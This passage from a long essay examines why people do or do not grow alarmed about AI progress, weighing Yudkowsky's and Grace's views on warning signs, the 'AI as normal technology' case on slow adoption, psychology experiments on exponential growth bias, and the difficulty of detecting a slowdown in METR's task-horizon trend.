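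In her account, people respond to danger by testing how worried others are. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. If the first remark gets only a joke in reply, concern fades. Someone worried enough to leave stakes their reputation on there being a fire, which makes it less embarrassing for the next person to follow. Eventually the people who left may form a group with its own loyalties, which others can join without standing out.

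This also helps explain why people express so many fears loudly, which is hard to account for if shame keeps everyone quiet. Grace isn't sure that the shame is about fear. She finds it just as hard to wear a cape in public, and expects she would find it hard to leave a room full of people filling in forms if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. She calls people "groupstruck" when the presence of others hampers them in any of these ways. She suspects that group pressure discourages caution somewhat overall, but allows that groups may sometimes be right to calm a nervous individual.

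She therefore advises people who have seen no good reason to act on AI not to start merely because no alarm is coming. They should look at the existing signals, and allow for the chance that being around other people has made them too relaxed. Those who are worried can speak up first, discuss their concerns in small groups, and collect evidence that others can cite. They can also build an alarm by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting people with authority to agree on what to do when AI crosses them. Yudkowsky noted in an earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*, that people who know about the bystander effect sometimes take responsibility because they realise that others might not.

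### Is the lack of alarms itself the problem?

A reader of Grace's essay replied that she had proved the wrong point. The reader accepted that natural alarms may well be rare but saw this as bad news, because creating common knowledge takes a lot of work and nobody will have done that work when a new danger appears. The reader named Covid-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and continuing global warming as cases in which the usual gradual process had failed.

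This is a good objection to taking comfort from Grace's examples. Asilomar and the ozone layer show that societies can act without an alarm, but she picked them from memory, as the reader did the disasters, and nobody in this exchange counted how often gradual concern arrives in time. The disasters also don't establish that the lack of an alarm was the problem. Covid produced plenty of common knowledge, yet people still disagreed about how cautious to be. Grace expects this, because even when everyone agrees that something is wrong, some will want to investigate while others will want to take drastic action.

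Both accounts predict that people will admit more worry in private than in public, so a survey that found this gap would not favor either account. They differ on what happens as evidence builds up.

| What to watch | If Yudkowsky is right | If Grace is right |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion in the field after each major advance | Timelines stay about as unclear as before, until very near the end | Opinion keeps moving as people discuss the evidence |
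| Public concern and precautions | They stay far too weak, and any panic has little to do with actual progress | They rise gradually, with setbacks, as evidence builds up |
| Respected people speaking out early | Equally respected people contradict them, and most others keep waiting | Each one makes it easier for the next, and groups form around them |
| People who promised to act "later" | They say "later" again after the next advance | Many act, at different points along the way |
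| Partial agreement, such as a survey showing that many colleagues worry | It does little, because it isn't common knowledge | It helps somewhat, even within a small group |

A late surge of concern wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, because he allowed that shortly before AGI the signs might become blatant enough to make it acceptable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away. A better test is whether concern grows early and leads to precautions. The public arguments of 2023 to 2026 offer some early evidence on this.

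Neither writer says how fast concern can grow, and whether it grows fast enough depends on the technology's doubling time. Concern that takes ten years to produce a rule might be adequate for a chemical that slowly damages the ozone layer, but a technology that doubles every seven months would have doubled 17 times by then. Grace herself writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people are, and suspects that by the time they agree to act, it will be too late.

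## The view that most observers are right to discount the alarm

Yudkowsky and Grace both treat calm in the face of danger as something that needs explaining. People who hold the third view think the public is calm about AI because the technology has changed most people's lives only a little so far and will change them gradually. The best-known defenders of this view are Narayanan and Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and have refined it since. A Carnegie Endowment paper of April 2026 on AI and jobs groups them with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient", as opposed to "the alarmed", such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

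In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and expect its capabilities to keep improving, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They called this strange, because their argument had never depended on models being weak. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many slow steps separate development from deployment.

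### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank list the obstacles that slow progress at each of the four steps from invention to adaptation, along with a way to measure that progress.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approach |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last details of making something work |
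| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, laws and social norms |

A high score at the first stage is weak evidence about the last stage. Narayanan gives the bar exam as an example. AI can pass it, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

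The last stage is the least predictable, because many people have to agree before anything changes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. Earlier software has already made many of the easy efficiency gains, and the remaining obstacle is often a regulation or another constraint that AI can't remove.

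Slow adoption may also hold back the technology itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its makers can improve it. Those failures take time to appear, and customers may not want to be test subjects. If this is true of AI in general, nobody can finish building a highly capable system in a laboratory before releasing it. The argument is weakest for programming, where a computer can test each attempt immediately.

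### What a calm person gets right

Some people judge AI by its effects, such as whether it has changed their job, their bills or their doctor's practice. Shumer would say their picture of AI is out of date. On the normal-technology view, they are paying attention to the right thing, and they are calm because the effects are still small.

In the spring of 2026, the economy as a whole gave observers little reason for alarm about jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson, who worries about AI's dangers, accepted the argument that AI would affect jobs slowly. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his reasons, American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job, but these figures are still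 hard to reconcile with the rapid, widespread job losses that Amodei has warned of.

Knowing what AI will be able to do also hasn't helped people much in foreseeing its effects, so someone who believed every warning about its capabilities would still have prepared for the wrong things. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. Many people also expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, while few expected so many people to take chatbots as companions.

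People who discount the alarm may still have reason to prepare. If AI capabilities arrive years before their effects, they give advance notice of those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor say their message isn't "nothing to see here", and they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb many kinds of harm and recover from them. Their argument gives a worker reason to doubt that his job will disappear next year, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI.

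Slow diffusion is a reason for calm about jobs, but much less so about deliberate harm such as cyberattacks. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system and retrain its staff, while a criminal can use one without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves in May 2026, in answer to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. For misuse, they rely on a separate argument about whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on governments strengthening society's defences. They add that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this.

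### How progress came to look unstoppable

Many well-informed people expect AI to bring a sudden transformation rather than slow effects. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces that expectation to a tradition of thought about history that is older than today's AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

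The modern version began with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In 1983 he declared that a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, was inevitable, even though nobody could yet predict the technical steps towards it. Ten years later he gave three mechanisms:

- technological progress keeps accelerating;
- intelligent machines build still more intelligent ones;
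- people race to build them first, because the winner gains so much.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn this into a law. He accepted that every technology levels off, but argued that a faster-growing one then takes over, so that overall progress stays exponential. He traced the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini find the same assumptions in Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* and in a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman explains the growth partly by incentives and costs but still treats it as certain.

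The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. He said only that superintelligence was likely if trends continued and it was technically possible, and he took his dates from surveys of experts. But about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Fisher and Severini suspect that the old belief in acceleration had shaped the answers Bostrom used as data.

They conclude that anyone who thinks AGI is near and will transform society has to defend three claims: that intelligence is possible without biology and recognisable when it arrives, that patterns from the past hold over the long run, and that new ideas arrive faster than new bottlenecks. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than ideas, and stays steady if the two keep pace. They cite an estimate by Bloom and other economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means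 society would have to double its research effort in that time to keep progress constant.

This is a strong argument against certainty about the coming decades, but it is weaker against short-term forecasts. Schrittwieser extended a measured trend by less than a year, which didn't require a law of history. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Even the figure about research is compatible with the alarm, because Amodei expects AI to supply the extra research effort.

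Fisher and Severini hold sceptics to the same standard. They note that Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted a levelling-off curve in 2005 and expected internet use to settle at about 72%. It is now around 92% in the United States.

They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and states that believe this will race to build it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

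### Whether alarm does harm of its own

Chilson and Frazier's reply to Shumer is mostly about the damage that fear can do. Both are affiliated with the Abundance Institute, where Chilson heads AI policy. They think anyone who opens an essay on AI with a pandemic that killed millions must know it will frighten people, and that frightened people prepare for disaster instead of learning to use the tools. They also say legislators already feel pressure to restrict AI because so many people fear it. They would rather see a tax credit for training workers in AI and more laws like Montana's, which limits the state's power to restrict people's use of AI.

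Chilson and Frazier accuse Shumer of contradicting himself, because he says that a few people are shaping the future and then describes making whole apps from a few sentences, as anybody could. But both can be true, since a handful of companies can decide what the next model will be able to do while millions of people decide how to use it. Chilson and Frazier's examples, such as researchers at Dartmouth Health using AI to find the urgent cases among thousands of patient messages, show that AI can be useful, but not how often it is or how many jobs it will replace.

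Their view is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's. They discount the alarm because they expect the change to be good, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow. If AI is "a genius coder in the pocket of anyone with a smartphone", as the first pair write, one of the usual barriers to adoption has already fallen. They would welcome evidence of very fast adoption, but it would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

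### What firms and programmers have done with AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18% said they used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, in answer to the same question. The share grew by a factor of about 1.2 in those eight months, while the task horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.2 even at METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in early 2031.

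With a yes-or-no question, a firm that uses AI to polish its emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Whoever answers for the firm may also not know what staff do with AI on their personal accounts. The survey therefore can't show how deeply firms use AI, but it suggests that most hadn't knowingly adopted it by the summer of 2026.

Software is a harder test of the sceptics' view, since programmers took to AI early and face few legal obstacles. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at several stages between writing code and people using the software. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their work, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

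A simple calculation shows how AI can speed up coding far more than it increases releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30%. If AI wrote the code instantly, they would still rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and agree to publish it. The 36% is just the share that fits the two results, and other explanations are possible. Programmers may be making many more small changes that add little, or starting projects they never finish.

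Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits predict this kind of gap. Shumer doesn't say how many people used the apps he made, so his account of his own work doesn't show it.

Demonstrations by AI companies can also leave out information needed to judge them. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that students often build simple operating systems as coursework, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

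### A billion users

People who think AI is spreading fast can point to ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, it grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling roughly every ten months. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) also cites a study of administrators, faculty, staff and students at one American institution of higher education, where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical models of diffusion would suggest. But one campus is weak evidence about a whole economy, and the paper notes that few researchers have measured how fast AI is spreading.

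Narayanan and Kapoor criticized an earlier version of this argument, a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They said the chart counted people trying a famous product out of curiosity, and that the number of users then took about a year to double. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in 2023, had grown just as fast at first and then disappointed. They were right that the first two months proved very little. But 1.2 billion users is six times the 200 million at which they thought growth had slowed, so growth continued well after the initial curiosity.

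Their better objection is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

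The first of these examples also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed the need to choose, so users didn't have to learn anything or change their habits. A product change can't change medical law, but poor design may explain some of what looks like slow human adaptation.

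OpenAI's figure and the Census figure can both be true because they count different things. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and someone who asks it for a recipe once a week counts as one of them. The Census Bureau counts American firms that use any AI in their business. Nor does either number measure how much work people do with AI. For that, one has to multiply:

gain in productivity ≈ share of working hours spent using AI × gain per hour of use

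Narayanan's slides derive a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points from the 2024 estimate that workers use AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their hours. Both ends of the range imply a 25% gain per hour of use. People surely use AI more now, but at the same gain per hour, workers would have to use it for 40% of their time to raise productivity by 10%. Even a twelvefold rise in users could leave use at work far below that level if most of them are asking for things like recipes.

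AI adoption may feel faster than it is because AI has so many users. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s waited for prices to fall, tried it at work first, and had years to get used to the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that new AI capabilities now reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, and hear that they will fall behind if they don't. The pair first dismissed the feeling of a tsunami as a cognitive bias, but later decided it had a real cause.

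### Which findings would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, and they call its core almost tautological. Their position is consistent, because they don't claim that capability will stall, but it also means that most news about AI doesn't test the thesis. The claim that AI's effects will take decades is not a tautology, though, and evidence could count against it long before decades have passed.

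The strongest evidence against this view would be a large rise in output per hour, within a few years of the capability appearing, in trades where law, safety or habit should have delayed it. Hospitals, banks and courts are therefore better places to look than software firms. In software, the sceptics will lose some of their best evidence if releases and downloads begin to catch up with the amount of code. A rise in ChatGPT's users to two billion would be much weaker evidence against them.

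Narayanan told Cotra that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Coding agents come close to this for programmers, who can tell when the agent has gone wrong, but an assistant for everybody would also have to be reliable for people who can't tell.

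He and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that both predictions are already false or soon will be. Whether the second is false is debatable, because an AI could beat professional persuaders without getting anyone to act against their own interests. If both predictions clearly failed, he and Kapoor would have misjudged what AI can do, but how fast organisations will adopt it would still be an open question.

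AI that improves itself would be a more serious problem for their argument. In their 2025 guide they thought that researchers were nowhere near building it, and that it wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory anyway. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself. Even if he is right, this could speed up work inside a few AI companies for some time before hospitals or law firms changed how they work.

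## Do people misjudge growth even when they are shown it?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested a general form of Amodei's claim that people see the present correctly but misjudge where growth is heading. They show people something that grows and ask how large it will become. People usually guess far too low, a tendency researchers call exponential growth bias.

The common explanation is that human intuition is linear. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research, quotes Stango and Zinman's definition of the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". This combines the claim that people guess low with the claim that they do so because they picture a straight line. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

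### Five numbers and a guess

In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the index in the tenth year. The values follow eˣ, rounded to whole numbers, so each is about 2.7 times the one before and the tenth is 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

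Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a formula. If a series follows y = e^(bx), it grows by a factor of e^b per year. People continue it as though the factor were α·e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α reflects their general willingness to name large numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, put α at 1 or a little above and β typically below 0.2.

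For the pollution index, b is 1, so the index grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72, each year. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 expects it to grow by a factor of only e^0.2, or about 1.22. Starting from 148 in year five, he predicts about 403 five years later, but the index reaches that level in year six.

| How someone continues 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Answer for the tenth year |
|---|---|
| The same growth factor every year | 22,026 |
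| The simplest polynomial through all five values | 4,353 |
| The formula with α = 1.1 and β = 0.2 | about 650 |
| A straight line through the last two values | 613 |
| The formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2 | about 403 |

The formula and the straight line give such similar answers here that this series can't tell them apart.

### Is 22,026 the right answer?

The five numbers can be continued in more than one way. A polynomial (a sum of powers of x, such as x² and x³) can pass exactly through all five and still give only 4,353 for the tenth year. Someone who continued the series that way would have made no mistake about the data but would still count among the 90%. Growth also tends to slow in real life, so people who have learned this from experience have a reason to answer low. The 90% figure therefore overstates how many people went wrong. The two-thirds who answered below about 2,200 are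 harder to excuse, since even the polynomial gives about twice that.

The British psychologist Gregory Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that people notice when a series is speeding up but assume a milder acceleration than exponential growth. He took another researcher's data on exponential growth and claimed that a polynomial explained people's answers better than a misjudged exponent.

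Wagenaar and Timmers had already run an experiment that could test this. If Jones was right, people who saw more data should have given higher answers, because a polynomial through more points contains higher powers and climbs faster. Wagenaar and Timmers expected lower answers, because they thought people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the same rise is split into more numbers. They showed 128 psychology students in Leiden a rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers, told them to assume that the process would go on "uninhibited", and gave them twenty seconds for each problem.

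The lines fitted to the answers imply that students guessed about 780 after seeing three numbers, 440 after five and 320 after seven. Constant growth would have given about 8,100. The polynomial predicts 737 for three numbers, close to the students' guess, but 4,035 for seven, far above their guess. More data made the guesses worse, apparently because a few widely spaced numbers give a stronger impression that the answer will be large. The students who saw fewer numbers were still no more sensitive to the rate of growth.

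People judge exponential series much better when they fall than when they grow. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, asked students in Utrecht to continue series that shrank exponentially. The best quarter got the answers right, and the median student took account of more than half of the exponent. Straight-line extrapolation can't explain these answers, because it would soon have gone below zero and exaggerated the decline, whereas most students still underestimated it.

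Timmers and Wagenaar think falling series are easier to judge because the largest changes come first, where people can see them. They suggested, for example, reporting how much petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol. The equivalent for AI would be reporting the falling price of a fixed piece of work.

The experiments may create part of the error. Harvey and Reimers point out that forecasting researchers have typically shown people a mix of rising and falling series. If people pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen that day, they will flatten every trend, even if they have no general difficulty with growth. A better test would give each person a single process and its growth rate.

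### When people know the rate

Schonger and Sele ran a test of this kind in March 2020 with 459 students at Swiss universities, and reported it in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). They left out students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked the rest not to use calculators. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and the others how long it would take to reach a million.

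| What the students knew | Median guess for cases after 30 days (true figure: about 1 million) | Guessed too few cases | Median guess for days until 1 million (true figure: 30) | Guessed too many days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 | 42% |
| Cases double every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 | 21% |

The question states the growth rule, so 15,000 is an error and not just another reading of the data. Cases double ten times in thirty days. The median answer from students who knew the percentage was roughly the number of cases after four doublings. The median from students who knew the doubling time was the number after eight, which is still too small by a factor of four.

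These answers aren't quite linear either. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives 8,571 cases after 30 days, a little over half of the median guess. In Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, the pair describe a compromise that Levy and Tasoff proposed:

belief = w × exponential growth + (1 − w) × linear growth

A w of 1 means a person judges growth correctly, and a w of 0 means they project it in a straight line. For growth of 26% a day, the median guess implies a w of less than 0.01. On a second question, with growth of 9% a day, the same group's median guess was 5,000 when the true figure was about 13,000, which implies a w of 0.15. Wagenaar's formula doesn't do better, because with α = 1 it also needs a different β for each question, 0.39 for the first and 0.63 for the second. "Intuition is linear" is a fair rough description of how people guess when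 growth is fast and given as a percentage, but it isn't a general rule.

The students who had to name a date did far better. Their median answer was exactly right, whether they knew the percentage or the doubling time. If people's errors were random, about half would be on the slow side, so the 42% and 21% in the table don't point to any general underestimation. Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in 1977 when they asked students in what year a falling series would reach a certain level. The right answer was 1980, and even fairly weak students said 1980 or 1982. Dates are partly just easier to estimate, since miscounting by one doubling changes the epidemic's size by a factor of two but its date by only three days, though the date is what a person needs when deciding when to prepare.

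The students knew about the bias but still showed it. At the end, Schonger and Sele showed them the 30-day question again and asked how others had done. Among those who knew the percentage, 83% believed that most other participants had guessed too low, as did 91% of those who knew the doubling time. Yet most people in both groups had guessed too low themselves.

The students also underestimated how many cases slowing the disease would prevent. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid in 30 days if handwashing and distancing cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The answer is about 985,000. The median guess was 8,600 among students given the percentages and 82,000 among those given doubling times. The second group's median answers to the two simpler questions were 256,000 and 15,000 cases, which would suggest an answer of about 241,000. When students given doubling times were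 asked how many days the measures would gain, their median answer was 50, which is correct.

These findings concern intuition. The students received the same ten francs however badly they guessed, and any of them could have found the answer on a phone. But *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites earlier work in which people showed the bias even when they were paid for accuracy or had a stronger background in mathematics. It also cites findings that the people who know least about exponential growth are especially confident in their wrong forecasts, which makes them unlikely to check the answer.

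### Growth on a chart

Newspaper readers usually see growth drawn as a curve, and people can misjudge growth more from a curve than from numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar report that in the 1975 research most people's β was about 0.20 for numbers but only 0.04 for graphs.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They varied the trend (linear or exponential), the amount of noise, the vertical scale, and whether people answered by pointing or with a number. People extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, which suggests they could read the charts, but they misjudged exponential curves. A logarithmic scale reduced these errors. On such a scale, each step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

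*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports a similar result from 122 people who each looked at 20 charts during the Covid-19 pandemic. They underestimated growth despite the constant news about infections, and did so most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was already well advanced.

Logarithmic scales cause their own mistakes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people shown a linear chart got about 90% correct on the descriptive questions, but around 40% chose the wrong answer when comparing how curves would grow. People shown a logarithmic chart did better on that comparison but misread the small marks between the main values. On another question, the linear group underestimated growth and the logarithmic group overestimated it. The choice of scale on a chart of AI progress can therefore push readers towards complacency or alarm, even when the data are accurate.

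### Does correcting the error change anyone's mind?

Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, they asked people to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. People's guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period, by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Someone who overestimates how powerful AI was two years ago could likewise underestimate how fast it has improved.

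In the second experiment, half the participants first read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than the other participants' did, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then guessed how many cases there would be after 15 days. Half first guessed the number at four earlier points, three days apart. Their final guesses were 173% higher than those of people who guessed only the final number, and they too were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

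The 173% figure is for guesses about cases. Lammers and colleagues don't say how much support for distancing rose, and report only P-values of 0.019 for the second experiment and 0.024 for the third. If the corrections had no effect on support, a difference at least as large as the one in each experiment would still turn up about one time in fifty. The results are reasonable evidence that understanding growth changes opinions in the expected direction, but P-values this low could come from either a small change or a large one. The experiments also didn't track whether people kept their distance.

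Wagenaar and Sagaria found that going year by year didn't help, while Lammers and colleagues found that going step by step did. The results probably differ because the participants were given different information. Wagenaar's participants had to work out the growth factor from the series, and those who got it wrong repeated the error every year. The Americans in Lammers's study already had the doubling time, so the steps only had to stop them from losing count of the doublings. If this explanation is right, people who hear "doubling every seven months" and count forward should do quite well, but people looking at a table of past results may not.

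### How much of this applies to AI

In these experiments, people were shown the figures or had followed them in the news every day, but few people have seen a series of AI task horizons. Most people form their opinion of AI from the tools they use, the news and what colleagues tell them. Someone who has never seen the figures can't have extrapolated them badly, so their lack of concern needs another explanation, such as using an outdated model or having a job that hasn't changed. Exponential growth bias better explains why some people who have heard the numbers are still unconcerned.

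METR and Schrittwieser already use the more helpful formats. METR gives its trend as a doubling time of seven months. A journalist who described the same trend as growth of about 10% a month would probably make readers underestimate it more. Schrittwieser predicted when models would work for eight hours, which is the sort of question that the Swiss students answered well.

The error also depends on how far ahead people look. Schonger and Sele's slower epidemic grows 9% a day and doubles not quite four times in 30 days. Students who knew its doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000 cases, slightly more than the true 13,000. Their large errors came with ten doublings. At METR's older pace, AI's task horizon takes a little over two years to double as many times as the slower epidemic, and nearly six years to double ten times. If students' guesses about a disease are any guide, someone who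 knows the doubling time of AI capability should be able to judge the next two years fairly well by intuition, but will probably be badly wrong about the next six.

The comparison with AI is limited because Schonger and Sele told the students that the disease would keep growing at a fixed rate, and nobody can promise this about AI. Someone who gives a low figure for AI in 2030 may have misjudged the doublings, or may expect growth to slow. An experimenter who marked every low answer as bias would be assuming that the sceptics are wrong.

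No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people measurements of AI progress and asked them to continue the trend. Such an experiment would be cheap. One group could see past task horizons, another could learn only the doubling time, and a third could watch successive models attempt the same job. Each participant would say when they expected AI to reach a given level and whether they expected growth to slow, so that the experimenter could distinguish bad arithmetic from doubt about the trend. A year later, the experimenter could compare the answers with what AI systems actually did, which nobody could do with Wagenaar's pollution index.

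## Can an early curve show whether growth will last?

A low forecast for AI in 2030 is sensible if growth is about to slow, but an apparent bend in the data so far may not show that it is. One team looked for a bend in METR's task horizons and concluded that it had begun in June 2025. Over the next fifteen months, the horizon grew more than tenfold.

### Why the bend stays hidden

Long before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L, y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), is almost identical to the exponential E = L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

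y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

So the curve falls below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential. Even at the midpoint, where it is half as high as the exponential, it is only one doubling behind.

Suppose a task horizon starts at two hours and at first doubles every four months. The table shows how it would grow with no ceiling, with a distant ceiling and with a near one.

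| Months later | No ceiling | Ceiling of 400 hours | Ceiling of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 8 hours | 7.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 15 hours | 11 hours |
| 20 | 64 hours | 55 hours | 25 hours |
| 32 | 512 hours | 225 hours | 37 hours |

After eight months, real measurements are too imprecise to tell these curves apart. For example, METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. Two years later, the highest curve is 14 times the lowest.

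The formula also shows how far ahead an observer can forecast from a curve that hasn't yet bent. If the observer would have noticed a 20% shortfall and hasn't, the ceiling must be at least five times the present level. That leaves room for 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of growth at four months per doubling. Forecasting further ahead requires some knowledge of the technology itself.

In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Constance Crozier tested how well an S-curve can be fitted before it levels off. Three perfect measurements would be enough, because the curve has only three parameters, but real measurements contain errors. She picked an S-curve at random, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve as more points came in. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase. They were still wrong in the nearly straight middle stretch, even with more than 40 points, and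 found the right curve only once it had started to level off. Real data would be harder to fit, since they may not follow an S-curve as hers did.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. With only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is far away.

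### How METR turns tests into a trend

For most tasks, METR takes the length to be the average time of the people who completed it. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) models the results with this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time. To measure growth, METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which amounts to fitting an exponential.

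An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for eight hours, which is roughly how Schrittwieser used it. The people METR times also come to each task without context, like a new employee, so someone who knew the project might need less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

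| Model | Released | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

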